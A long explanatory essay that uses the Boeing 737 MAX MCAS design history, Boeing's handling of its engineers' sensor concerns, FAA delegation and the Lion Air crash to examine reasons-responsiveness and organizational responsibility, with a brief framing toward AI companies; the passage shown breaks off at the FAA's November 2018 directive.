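# The Boeing 737 MAX and other cases where engineers' safety concerns did not change the system, and what they imply for AI companies

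## How people, organizations and machines respond to reasons

The Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, entered airline service in May 2017 with a software function that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was new to commercial aircraft. It relied on an angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". The aircraft was vulnerable, and Boeing delivered it without fixing the problem. In October 2018 and March 2019 false AOA readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report for the House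 Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the email.

The engineer had recognised a safety reason, a fact that counts in favour of changing or stopping something because it may cause harm. But the finished aircraft behaved as it would have if nobody had recognised it. Similar failures to act on safety reasons occurred at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, at General Motors over an ignition switch and at Uber over a self-driving test car. They may also occur at companies that develop AI, because their staff also raise concerns (questions, objections or warnings that express a safety reason) about systems that none of them controls alone. Judging who was in control in such cases, and who deserves blame, requires some account of what it is to respond to a reason.

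### Guidance control

The most influential account of this kind comes from the debate on free will. *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of Fischer and Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), describes the control a person needs in order to be morally responsible for an act, which they call guidance control. The mechanism, meaning whatever process leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation, must be the person's own and must be moderately reasons-responsive.

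An agent can have guidance control over an act without having been able to do otherwise. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses a man named Jones who decides to keep some money while a devil stands ready to force that same choice at the first sign of wavering. Jones never wavers, so the devil never acts. Fischer holds that Jones can be responsible even though he could not have chosen otherwise, because responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act. By the same reasoning, a manager who willingly approves a dangerous product is not excused because superiors would have overruled a refusal.

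Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and act differently because of them. Fischer and Ravizza divide it into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. It is hard to say how much of each moral responsibility requires. If an agent had to recognise and act on every sufficient reason, a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but steals out of weakness of will would escape blame. If responding on a single possible occasion were enough, the requirement would be too weak. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, an essay on the theory and autism, describes a thief who would hold back only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading one particular novel. This thief would meet the weak requirement, but hardly anyone would say the thief was in control.

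Moderate responsiveness lies between the two. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) defines it as regular receptivity to reasons combined with weak reactivity to them. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there is an understandable pattern of possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. It is weakly reactive if the agent also does otherwise for that reason in at least one such scenario. Some of the reasons the agent recognises must be moral, but the reasons acted on need not be.

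Todd and Tognazzini use the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 to show why responsiveness to reasons requires a pattern of judgements. The buyer would have seen a sufficient reason not to buy if the ticket had cost $5 million. But if the same buyer would not have seen that $6 million is also too much, something is wrong with the buyer's grasp of reasons, and the correct judgement about $5 million looks like a fluke. Only a pattern makes it plausible that an agent had the ability to see the reason that was actually there.

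Fischer and Ravizza require only a single instance of acting on a reason, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can act on one reason can act on any other. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* shows the asymmetry. Matilda is waltzing and would stop for $1,000 or more, but she would not stop on hearing that her mother had been badly hurt, though she would admit that she ought to. She recognizes the reason, and her willingness to stop for money shows that she is able to stop for reasons, so she has no excuse for continuing to dance.

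Critics have attacked the claim about reactivity more than any other part of the theory. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left the house in ten years but would run out if it were on fire. Under the theory, that one instance of reactivity makes Fred responsible for staying indoors, which seems harsh. Fischer replied that the theory could require more reactivity, so that responding only in extreme circumstances would no longer suffice. Todd and Tognazzini criticise the receptivity condition instead. Their character Tony can see a person's pain as a reason not to slap them, unless that person is you. Tony's general pattern of recognition meets this condition, so Tony counts as responsible for slapping you, despite being unable to see the one reason that mattered. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason, as well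 as being receptive in general.

The remaining part of guidance control is ownership, which rules out mechanisms that someone else has implanted, for instance by brainwashing. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their choices affect the world, accept that they are fair targets for attitudes such as resentment, and base both views on evidence. One problem is that people might escape responsibility by declining to see themselves as fair targets. Mele describes such a person, and Fischer has said he is willing to consider dropping that condition.

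### Five steps from a concern to a changed product

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extended the idea of guidance control from persons to automated systems. On this account, a system's behaviour should vary with the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking), and its outcomes should be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). In the company that builds such a system, the person who sees a reason is often not the person with the power to act on it. Five things have to happen before a concern can change a product. An invented maker of hospital infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in, can illustrate them.

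1. Someone recognises a reason. A software tester notices that a worn key sometimes registers twice, so that a nurse who types 5 gets 55, and realises that this could kill a patient.
2. That person reports it. The tester files the fault in the company's defect system and describes how to reproduce it.
3. Others judge it. A review group estimates how often keys wear that far and what an elevenfold dose does.
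4. Someone with authority decides. The product manager postpones the release by six weeks.
5. The product changes. Programmers make the pump ask the nurse to confirm any repeated digit, and technicians install the new software on pumps already in hospitals.

Any of these steps can fail, leaving a pump that delivers 55 when the nurse types 5. The tester may blame the double digit on clumsy typing, or mention it over lunch but not file a report. The review group may classify it as a keypad problem and send it to the supplier, which doesn't act on it. The manager may postpone the fix until the next version. The programmers may finish the fix while hospitals keep using pumps that nobody has updated.

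The tester recognised a reason and acted on it by filing the report, and so has responded to it as an individual. The company has not responded yet. Its ability to recognise the reason (receptivity) depends on the reporting and judging steps, and its ability to act on it (reactivity) depends on the decision and the change. These steps describe the company whether it is a moral agent with capacities of its own or only an organised group of people, which is a further question. The pump can't recognise reasons. It handles a worn key correctly only if somebody has designed it to, so a decision in the tester's favour protects no patient until the changed software reaches the ward.

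Fischer and Ravizza's test for reactivity is too lenient for organizations, because a company does not have a single power to act on reasons, as a person arguably does. The pump maker may be able to correct a spelling mistake on the display in an afternoon but have no workable way to stop a release once the sales staff have promised delivery dates. It is then like Fred, who can move for a fire but for little else. It may also be like Tony, if its review process catches every kind of fault except those due to wear because the laboratory tests only new pumps. A long list of corrected faults is therefore weak evidence about how the company would treat a particular concern. It is more useful to ask whether a reason of that kind, raised at that stage by someone in that position, could have changed the product.

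### Divergence, ignorance and reasoned rejection

Divergence occurs when members of an organization recognise a safety reason but the organization and its product behave as if it did not exist. One can test for it by asking whether the product would have behaved differently if nobody had recognised the reason. If a tester finds a safety problem with a pump, but the hospital receives the same pump it would have received had the tester been ill that week, the answer is no.

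The test for divergence is similar to one in the literature on control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains tracking to mean that the system would have acted differently if the reason had been different. That test varies the reason itself (suppose keys did not wear out), whereas the test for divergence holds the danger fixed and varies only whether anyone noticed it, to find out what people's knowledge contributed.

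A "no" can also come from ignorance or reasoned rejection, so it does not prove divergence by itself. In a case of ignorance, nobody recognised the reason, so the company wasted no knowledge, and the remedy is better testing rather than better channels. Reasoned rejection is harder to tell apart from divergence, because someone did recognise the reason, but others weighed it properly and other reasons outweighed it. Suppose the review group finds that keys register twice only after fifteen years of use, that the company scraps every pump after eight, and that a confirmation step would slow nurses down in emergencies. Leaving the software alone may then be right, and the pump behaves exactly as it would have if nobody had noticed the double keypresses.

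A second counterfactual, like the one in the concert ticket example, distinguishes the two. Suppose the reason were stronger and the process stayed the same. If the fault had appeared on two-year-old keys, would this group, working in this way, have recommended the change? If so, the group was weighing the reason. If it would have closed the file anyway, because the release date was settled or because nobody opened the attachment, then the meeting made no difference and the case is one of divergence. Proper weighing also has to draw on what the organization already knows. If a group assumes that pumps last eight years, while the repair department has records of twenty-year-old pumps still in use on the wards, it has weighed a weaker reason than the one it was given.

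Nobody denies that Boeing discussed its engineers' concerns, so much of the argument is about the quality of those discussions. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty AOA sensor and had seen no need to redesign MCAS, because flight crews could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. The Committee's staff concluded that engineers had asked the right questions, but that colleagues had dismissed those questions or resolved them inadequately.

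### Four kinds of responsibility

Finding a divergence does not settle who is responsible, or in what sense. Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame for a wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, base it on intention, knowledge or control. Answerability means owing others an explanation and justification of what one did. Liability means being legally bound to pay or be punished, with or without moral fault. A preventive duty is a duty, held in advance, to see that a harm does not happen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide responsibility slightly differently, treating legal liability as the legal side of culpability and separating the explanations people owe one another from those public agents owe to a public forum.

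Suppose the pump manager reads the tester's report, delays the correction for three months to meet a delivery date, and a patient dies of an overdose. The manager is to blame. The tester did what the job allowed and is not to blame, but the family is entitled to an answer if they ask what the tester saw and whom the tester told. A court may order the company to pay damages, under some rules without finding anyone at fault. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The manager already had a duty to prevent the harm on the day the report arrived.

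Changing the facts changes which of the four apply. If no nurse ever happens to encounter a worn key, the company owes no damages, but the manager has still breached the preventive duty and still deserves blame for risking patients' safety. If no reasonable testing would have found the fault, nobody is blameworthy, though the company may still be strictly liable and its managers may still be answerable. Baum and colleagues defend this sort of answerability for people who deploy AI agents, arguing that they are answerable regardless of fault because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

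Blame is the hardest of the four to place when the five steps run through many people. The tester filed a report, the review group relied on the supplier's figures for wear, and the manager relied on the review group. The patient died, and each of them has a sincere excuse. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce it even without machine learning. They expect that if the problem goes unaddressed, people who can count on escaping blame will have less incentive to take care, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. People will also find it harder to direct their resentment at a legitimate target, which may increase the wish for a scapegoat. Strict liability helps victims get compensation, but it does less to make anyone careful, because the company pays and the manager who put off the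 correction may never notice the cost.

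## How MCAS was designed and what engineers asked about it, 2012 to 2017

Boeing engineers recognised a safety reason and reported it, the first two of the five steps, several times before the 737 MAX entered service. Most of the evidence comes from emails, test records and interviews that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gathered over 18 months. Staff of the Committee's Democratic majority wrote the Committee's report, and they judge Boeing harshly. But they quote the internal documents at length, so readers can often judge an exchange for themselves.

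### From larger engines to MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new Airbus A320 that burned less fuel. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737, whose latest version was the 737 Next Generation (NG). The 737 sits low because it dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit bigger ones, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

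The new position changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. If a pilot added thrust while the nose was already high, the nose pitched up further, which increased the risk of a stall, where the wings lose lift and the aircraft drops. It also changed how the controls felt. To certify an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, in which the resistance pilots feel as they pull back on the control column has to change smoothly. On the MAX, the resistance slackened. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it chose software.

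MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose mainly with the elevators, hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge that follow the control column. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer with a switch, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. When MCAS received a high AOA reading, it tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, but only if the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted.

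The MAX had an AOA sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between left and right from flight to flight. If the sensor in use falsely reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and would keep doing so unless the pilots knew how to disable it. AOA sensors stick out of the fuselage and sometimes fail. The House Committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged them on US aircraft.

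Boeing had already designed a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That earlier version took data from at least two AOA sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Tanker pilots could also override it by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, pilots had to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, a step in the existing emergency procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer (one that moves by itself).

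### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare conditions, at high speed and with both the AOA and the G-force (the load that builds up in a hard turn) above certain values. It could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. By early 2016, however, test pilots had found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

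The stabilizer has to move further at low speed because the air flows over it more slowly. An aircraft can also approach a low-speed stall gently, without the G-forces of a hard turn, so the new version could not require a high G-force to activate. A false reading from one AOA sensor was now enough to activate MCAS.

Repeated MCAS activations can leave pilots unable to hold the nose up. Suppose a sensor is stuck on a high reading, and after each activation the pilots, distracted by other alarms, trim the nose back up by 1.5 degrees before MCAS acts again. That is easily enough to cancel a movement of 0.6 degrees, the original limit. But under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, each cycle leaves the stabilizer 1 degree further nose-down, so after four cycles it is 4 degrees out of position. The pilots have to pull harder and harder on the column, until the elevators can no longer counteract the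 larger stabilizer.

If the pilots do not trim, two activations move the stabilizer 5 degrees, whereas under the original limit they would move it only 1.2 degrees. Indonesian accident investigators tried this in a simulator after the first crash and, according to the House Committee, found that the column had become too heavy to move after the second activation. The Committee also reports that Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the redesign or analyse how the new version would behave after single or multiple failures.

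### Hazard classes and single failures

Aircraft designers class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, according to the worst effect they are likely to have. A major failure reduces safety margins or adds noticeably to the crew's work. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a few people, and a catastrophic one is likely to kill many, usually with the loss of the aircraft. By convention, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion.

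No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it seems. The House Committee quotes this rule from an FAA circular on small aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners.

The class chosen for a failure can determine how many sensors a function needs. Suppose an AOA sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that depends on this sensor alone would just meet the limit for a major failure but would fail 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If the failure were catastrophic, the rule on single failures would prohibit the design. Now suppose the function acts only when two sensors agree, and the sensors fail independently. Both would give a false reading in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

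Boeing classified an uncommanded activation of MCAS as major. Because of this classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator or look at repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, a news article on the Indonesian investigation. A single sensor also met the certification requirements because the failure was only major. The investigators wrote that MCAS should have had a "fail-safe design concept and redundant system", as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

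The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar emergency, and stop it quickly. The House Committee says Boeing assumed this would take four seconds, while AirlineRatings says three, perhaps because only one of them counts the time needed to recognize the problem. Both figures came from FAA guidance.

Two other investigations criticised this assumption, and the House Committee's staff quote both. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel of aviation authorities that reported to the FAA in October 2019, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Its analysis of past accidents suggested that pilots may take significantly longer to react. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates accidents, found that Boeing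 had not evaluated all the alerts that a faulty AOA sensor would set off at the same time as MCAS. A runaway stabilizer normally comes without those alerts, so the two emergencies look different to pilots.

Boeing's reasoning was also circular. It put the failure in a lower hazard class because of an optimistic assumption about pilots, and because of that class it did not run the simulator tests that might have shown the assumption was wrong.

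### Authorized representatives

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to authorized representatives (ARs), employees of the manufacturer who check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. ARs at Boeing were paid by a company that wanted the MAX certified on time and at low cost, but they had to represent the FAA when deciding whether the design complied.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

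In 2016, at the height of this work, Boeing surveyed its ARs. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee. The survey covered ARs in general, so it does not show that anyone pressured the few who dealt with MCAS, but it suggests why an AR might hesitate to take a concern outside the company. The Department of Transportation's inspector general has also reported on the problem. In November 2018, the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on ARs, in a matter unrelated to the crash the month before.

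The Committee's staff count four instances on the MAX in which ARs failed to represent the FAA's interests. In three, which concerned MCAS, ARs knew of a worrying test result, an engineer's doubts or a plan to present MCAS as nothing new, and there is no evidence that they told the FAA. The fourth concerned an alert that should have warned pilots when the two AOA sensors disagreed. In August 2017, after certification, Boeing told its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. An AR agreed to wait until 2020 for the fix and did not tell the FAA. The staff acknowledge that not all of these instances broke FAA rules. No rule specifically required Boeing to pass on its engineers' concerns about MCAS.

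### What the engineers asked

The earliest of these concerns arose from simulator tests in 2012. On 1 November an engineer in the group responsible for the MAX's stability and control emailed two test pilots about sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by teamwork, had recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than 10 seconds and had found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots trained in MCAS, or aware of it, would respond fast enough for Boeing to treat the failure as hazardous, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow and "step up to catastrophic".

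In its coordination sheets, internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS, Boeing chose the lower class and rated the failure as hazardous, given "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". It also recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had been catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. These ratings applied to a wind-up turn, which airline pilots do not normally fly, and this may be why they differ from the "major" rating that the Indonesian investigators found. Boeing issued six versions of the sheet with the 10-second finding between 2015 and 2018. At least four ARs prepared, reviewed, approved or received them. Boeing told the House Committee that it had no record of sharing any of them with the FAA and no obligation to do so.

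A test with two pilots cannot show how common slow reactions would be among airline crews, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. The concern reached the third step, because others at Boeing judged it and recorded the result. Their judgement depended on pilots being trained to recognise the problem, but Boeing later decided that pilots did not need to know that MCAS existed.

In February 2013, an engineer proposed giving the MAX a synthetic airspeed indicator like the Boeing 787's, which estimates speed by computer so that pilots can compare the estimate with the usual measurements. The proposal did reach managers with the authority to approve it, but they rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Neither reason concerned whether the indicator would work. The proposal was not directly about MCAS, but a faulty AOA sensor also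 produced false airspeed and altitude readings on the first accident flight, and a second estimate of speed might have helped the crew work out which instruments to believe.

On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an AR asked about single sensor failures, adding, "or is there some checking that occurs?" The House Committee's chapter on MCAS does not record a reply. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the AR did not take the question to the FAA. Three months later, Boeing approved the redesign, which gave MCAS about four times as much power over the stabilizer while it still depended on one sensor.

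The same engineer returned to the subject after a test flight on 13 June 2016, in which MCAS worked against a pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft at low speed. The engineer studied the flight data, saw that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended logging a "squawk", a problem report that Boeing tracks until somebody resolves it. One of the test pilots did so. The engineer also worried about false data, and an email of 15 June put the question in general terms: "What happens when we have faulty AOA or Mach number?" (The Mach number is the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.)

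A colleague replied that in such a case "MCAS shuts down immediately", but it did not do so on the accident flights. The colleague may have been thinking of a sensor that plainly stops working, which software can detect. But software that reads only one sensor cannot easily tell a false high angle from a real one.

On 16 June another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue or a certification issue. Four days later a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabilizer would be far out of position, as in the example of the 1-degree cycles. The colleague had described a way the aircraft could be lost, but treated it as an exception to the view that this was not a safety issue.

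A meeting on 22 June 2016 settled both matters. According to the minutes, participants had "some discussion" of a falsely high AOA or Mach reading setting off MCAS. They concluded that other systems would also react to the failure, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, that "MCAS is small in comparison", and that there was "no need to redesign". They did agree to raise the AOA at which MCAS would act, to stop it from undoing the pilot's trim at low speed, and called this an "easy fix". They noted that the squawk involved "no real requirement violation", but that the change would reduce the pilots' workload during certification demonstrations. They planned no additional flight tests.

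Boeing's defence is therefore accurate but incomplete. The company says its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and judged that crews could manage it with known techniques. In a December 2018 presentation, Boeing similarly told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated unintended activation of MCAS and judged it no worse than a single activation. Boeing acknowledged in the presentation that this reasoning was in an email about the June 2016 meeting, not in the formal certification records.

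This counts as a reasoned rejection only if the group weighed the danger properly, and there is little evidence that it did. The minutes do not compare one activation with several, and Boeing had not tested several in a row. The minutes also omit the 2012 simulator result, although it was in the coordination sheets. MCAS may have been minor compared with the other systems when its limit was 0.6 degrees, but by then the limit had been 2.5 degrees for almost three months. The group also appears to have treated the other reactions to a bad sensor as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the NTSB later concluded that several alerts at once add to the pilots' workload and can keep them from seeing which procedure to follow first.

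In the participants' defense, they had a specific complaint to address, about trimming at low speed, and they dealt with it. The question about faulty data was added to the agenda, and there is no record of anyone present pressing it. But that made the meeting a poor place to settle whether one sensor could bring down the aircraft, and the House Committee's account of MCAS mentions no better meeting at Boeing before certification.

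### Training, cost and the "new function"

Other considerations, including pilot training, had much more influence on the design. The FAA has five levels of training, from A to E, for pilots moving to a new version of an aircraft. For Level A, pilots may only have to read a bulletin. Level B allows lectures or a computer course, followed by a test, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted NG pilots to be able to fly the MAX with no more than Level B training. Teal told the House Committee's staff that this was "a design objective".

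Airlines had good reason to want the same thing, because simulator sessions are expensive and there were few simulators. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. In December 2011 Boeing had signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, agreeing to pay Southwest $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing would also reimburse Southwest for training beyond 10 hours, or for any simulator training that the FAA required. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

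In July 2014, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked Leverkuhn and Teal to intervene with the FAA group that would set the training level, because the group would not give a preliminary answer until late 2016. Forkner warned of "tremendous risk" to the programme, since some early customers would not find enough simulators if the FAA required more than Level B training.

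MCAS threatened this goal because it was new. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed the problem. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, every "new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. The group wrote in its notes that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", and one member emailed the notes to colleagues on 7 June. The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. An AR agreed to the plan.

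Boeing replies that the team decided to keep the name MCAS, and that its employees told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name over many years and expressly called it new. The House Committee's staff accept that Boeing gave regulators information about MCAS and that it was technically part of the speed trim system. They object to the motive for describing it as part of speed trim, which is stated plainly in the meeting notes. The description was also misleading about how the aircraft behaved. The Indonesian investigators found that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did, and that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake one for the other.

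Boeing also dropped a planned light that would have told pilots when MCAS had failed. A design memo of November 2012 included the light, but Boeing later used the existing speed trim warning light to cover MCAS failures as well. In an internal email of May 2014, a Boeing employee asked whether pilots needed such a warning at all: "after all, what would the crew do?" The dropped light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly, so it would not have identified the fault that caused the crashes, but it would have told every MAX pilot that MCAS existed.

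At 11:16 a.m. on 30 March 2016, about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual and the training material. He described it as operating "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought that Forkner should have been told, but neither was certain that he had been.

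Managers gave cost and training as their reasons for rejecting the synthetic airspeed indicator, but there is no such direct evidence that these incentives led Boeing to use a single AOA sensor for MCAS. The Committee's staff attribute the lack of redundancy to Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, and Leverkuhn and Teal said they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. But the training goal gave Boeing a reason not to revisit its assumptions about pilots. If Boeing had concluded that crews needed practice to cope with a false activation, it would have had to give up Level B training or change the design.

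### What the programme's leaders and the FAA knew

Teal, the chief project engineer, was responsible for the design, testing and certification of the MAX. He told the House Committee's staff that when he approved the redesign in March 2016, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single AOA sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. Leverkuhn had not heard of the 10-second result either. Teal had relied on the programme's engineers, and said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." They reported to the heads of their own specialities, such as structures or propulsion, and not directly to him.

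Teal, the chief project engineer, had known for years that MCAS could affect pilot training. In May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues and risks. One was whether the MAX would stay within 16 hours of Level B training, and it mentioned an autopilot change that the addition of MCAS had made necessary. Teal did not recall this concern when the Committee's staff asked about it. The list shows he knew about the effect on training almost three years before the redesign, but he still had not heard about the effect of a failed sensor on the day the redesign was approved.

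Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the new version during certification flights. The JATR agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But it found that the information had gone in fragments to groups that were not in contact with one another, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the low-speed role. FAA specialists could not have learned from the documents what data MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, which formally examine unusual features, but none was specifically about MCAS. The JATR believed that with full knowledge the FAA would probably have required one, and would then likely have discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

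The inspector general similarly concluded that FAA engineers did not examine MCAS closely because Boeing had given the FAA limited information in its early briefings and had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would act only in certain conditions. The JATR and the inspector general thus support the House Committee's main findings on communication with the FAA, and the JATR and the NTSB support those on pilots' reactions. The committee's account of Boeing's motives relies more on its own reading of the company's emails and notes, though the wording of the 2013 plan is hard to interpret any other way.

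Boeing may not have broken the certification rules. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS. Its draft report of February 2019, which the FAA never completed, noted gaps in what Boeing had supplied but identified no "noncompliances". The House Committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. A manufacturer could comply with them without disclosing its engineers' questions about a single sensor or its test pilot's slow reaction.

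## The crashes, the inquiries and the courts, 2017 to 2026

Within three months of the MAX's first passenger flight, Boeing knew that the AOA Disagree alert did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert warns of a mismatch between the two AOA sensors, and Boeing had meant it to be standard on every MAX, as it was on the NG. But the supplier's software activated the alert only on aircraft with an AOA gauge, an optional extra that most airlines had not bought.

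Boeing reviewed the fault in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and put off the repair until 2020. It kept delivering aircraft without a working alert, and told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash. Boeing later said that its senior leaders had also not known about the fault until after that crash. Its conclusion about safety had some basis, because the alert could not have stopped MCAS and pilots do not need it to fly the aircraft. But a disagreement between the sensors mattered more on the MAX than on the NG, because it could mean that MCAS was about to act on a false reading.

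### A warning from the factory

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737, raised a different concern in 2018. Boeing was increasing output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month while parts arrived late and employees worked long overtime. More and more jobs were done out of sequence, after the aircraft had left the station meant for them. In June Pierson emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended stopping the line until the plant caught up. He added that, for the first time, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.

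The two met in July. Boeing did not stop the production line, and Pierson retired in August. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board, and testified to Congress in December 2019. Boeing replied that no investigating authority had linked conditions at Renton to the crashes, which was true in 2019. Unlike the engineers who asked about MCAS, Pierson had taken the concern directly to someone with the authority to act on it. But the concern was about assembly mistakes, and slowing production would not have changed the design of MCAS or its reliance on a single sensor.

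### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali replaced the left AOA sensor on a nearly new Lion Air MAX with a second-hand one. The replacement triggered MCAS on the first accident flight because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanic had done the installation test, which should have exposed the error.

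That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker started at take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the pilots had retracted the flaps. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them use the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they completed the flight. The captain's log entry mentioned airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta treated the fault as an airspeed problem and released the aircraft for the next morning's flight.

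The crew of flight 610 faced the same failure without knowing what had solved it the night before. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little to counter MCAS. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, and a rescue diver died during the recovery, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

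The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. Besides the design and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the factors included the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete log entry and how the crew divided the work in the cockpit. The list also included the missing AOA Disagree alert, which Boeing's 2017 review had found had no effect on safety. If the alert had worked, the crew on 28 October could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to check the sensor they had just installed.

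### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning airlines that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer push the nose down repeatedly. It instructed crews to treat this as a runaway stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines by name a few days later.

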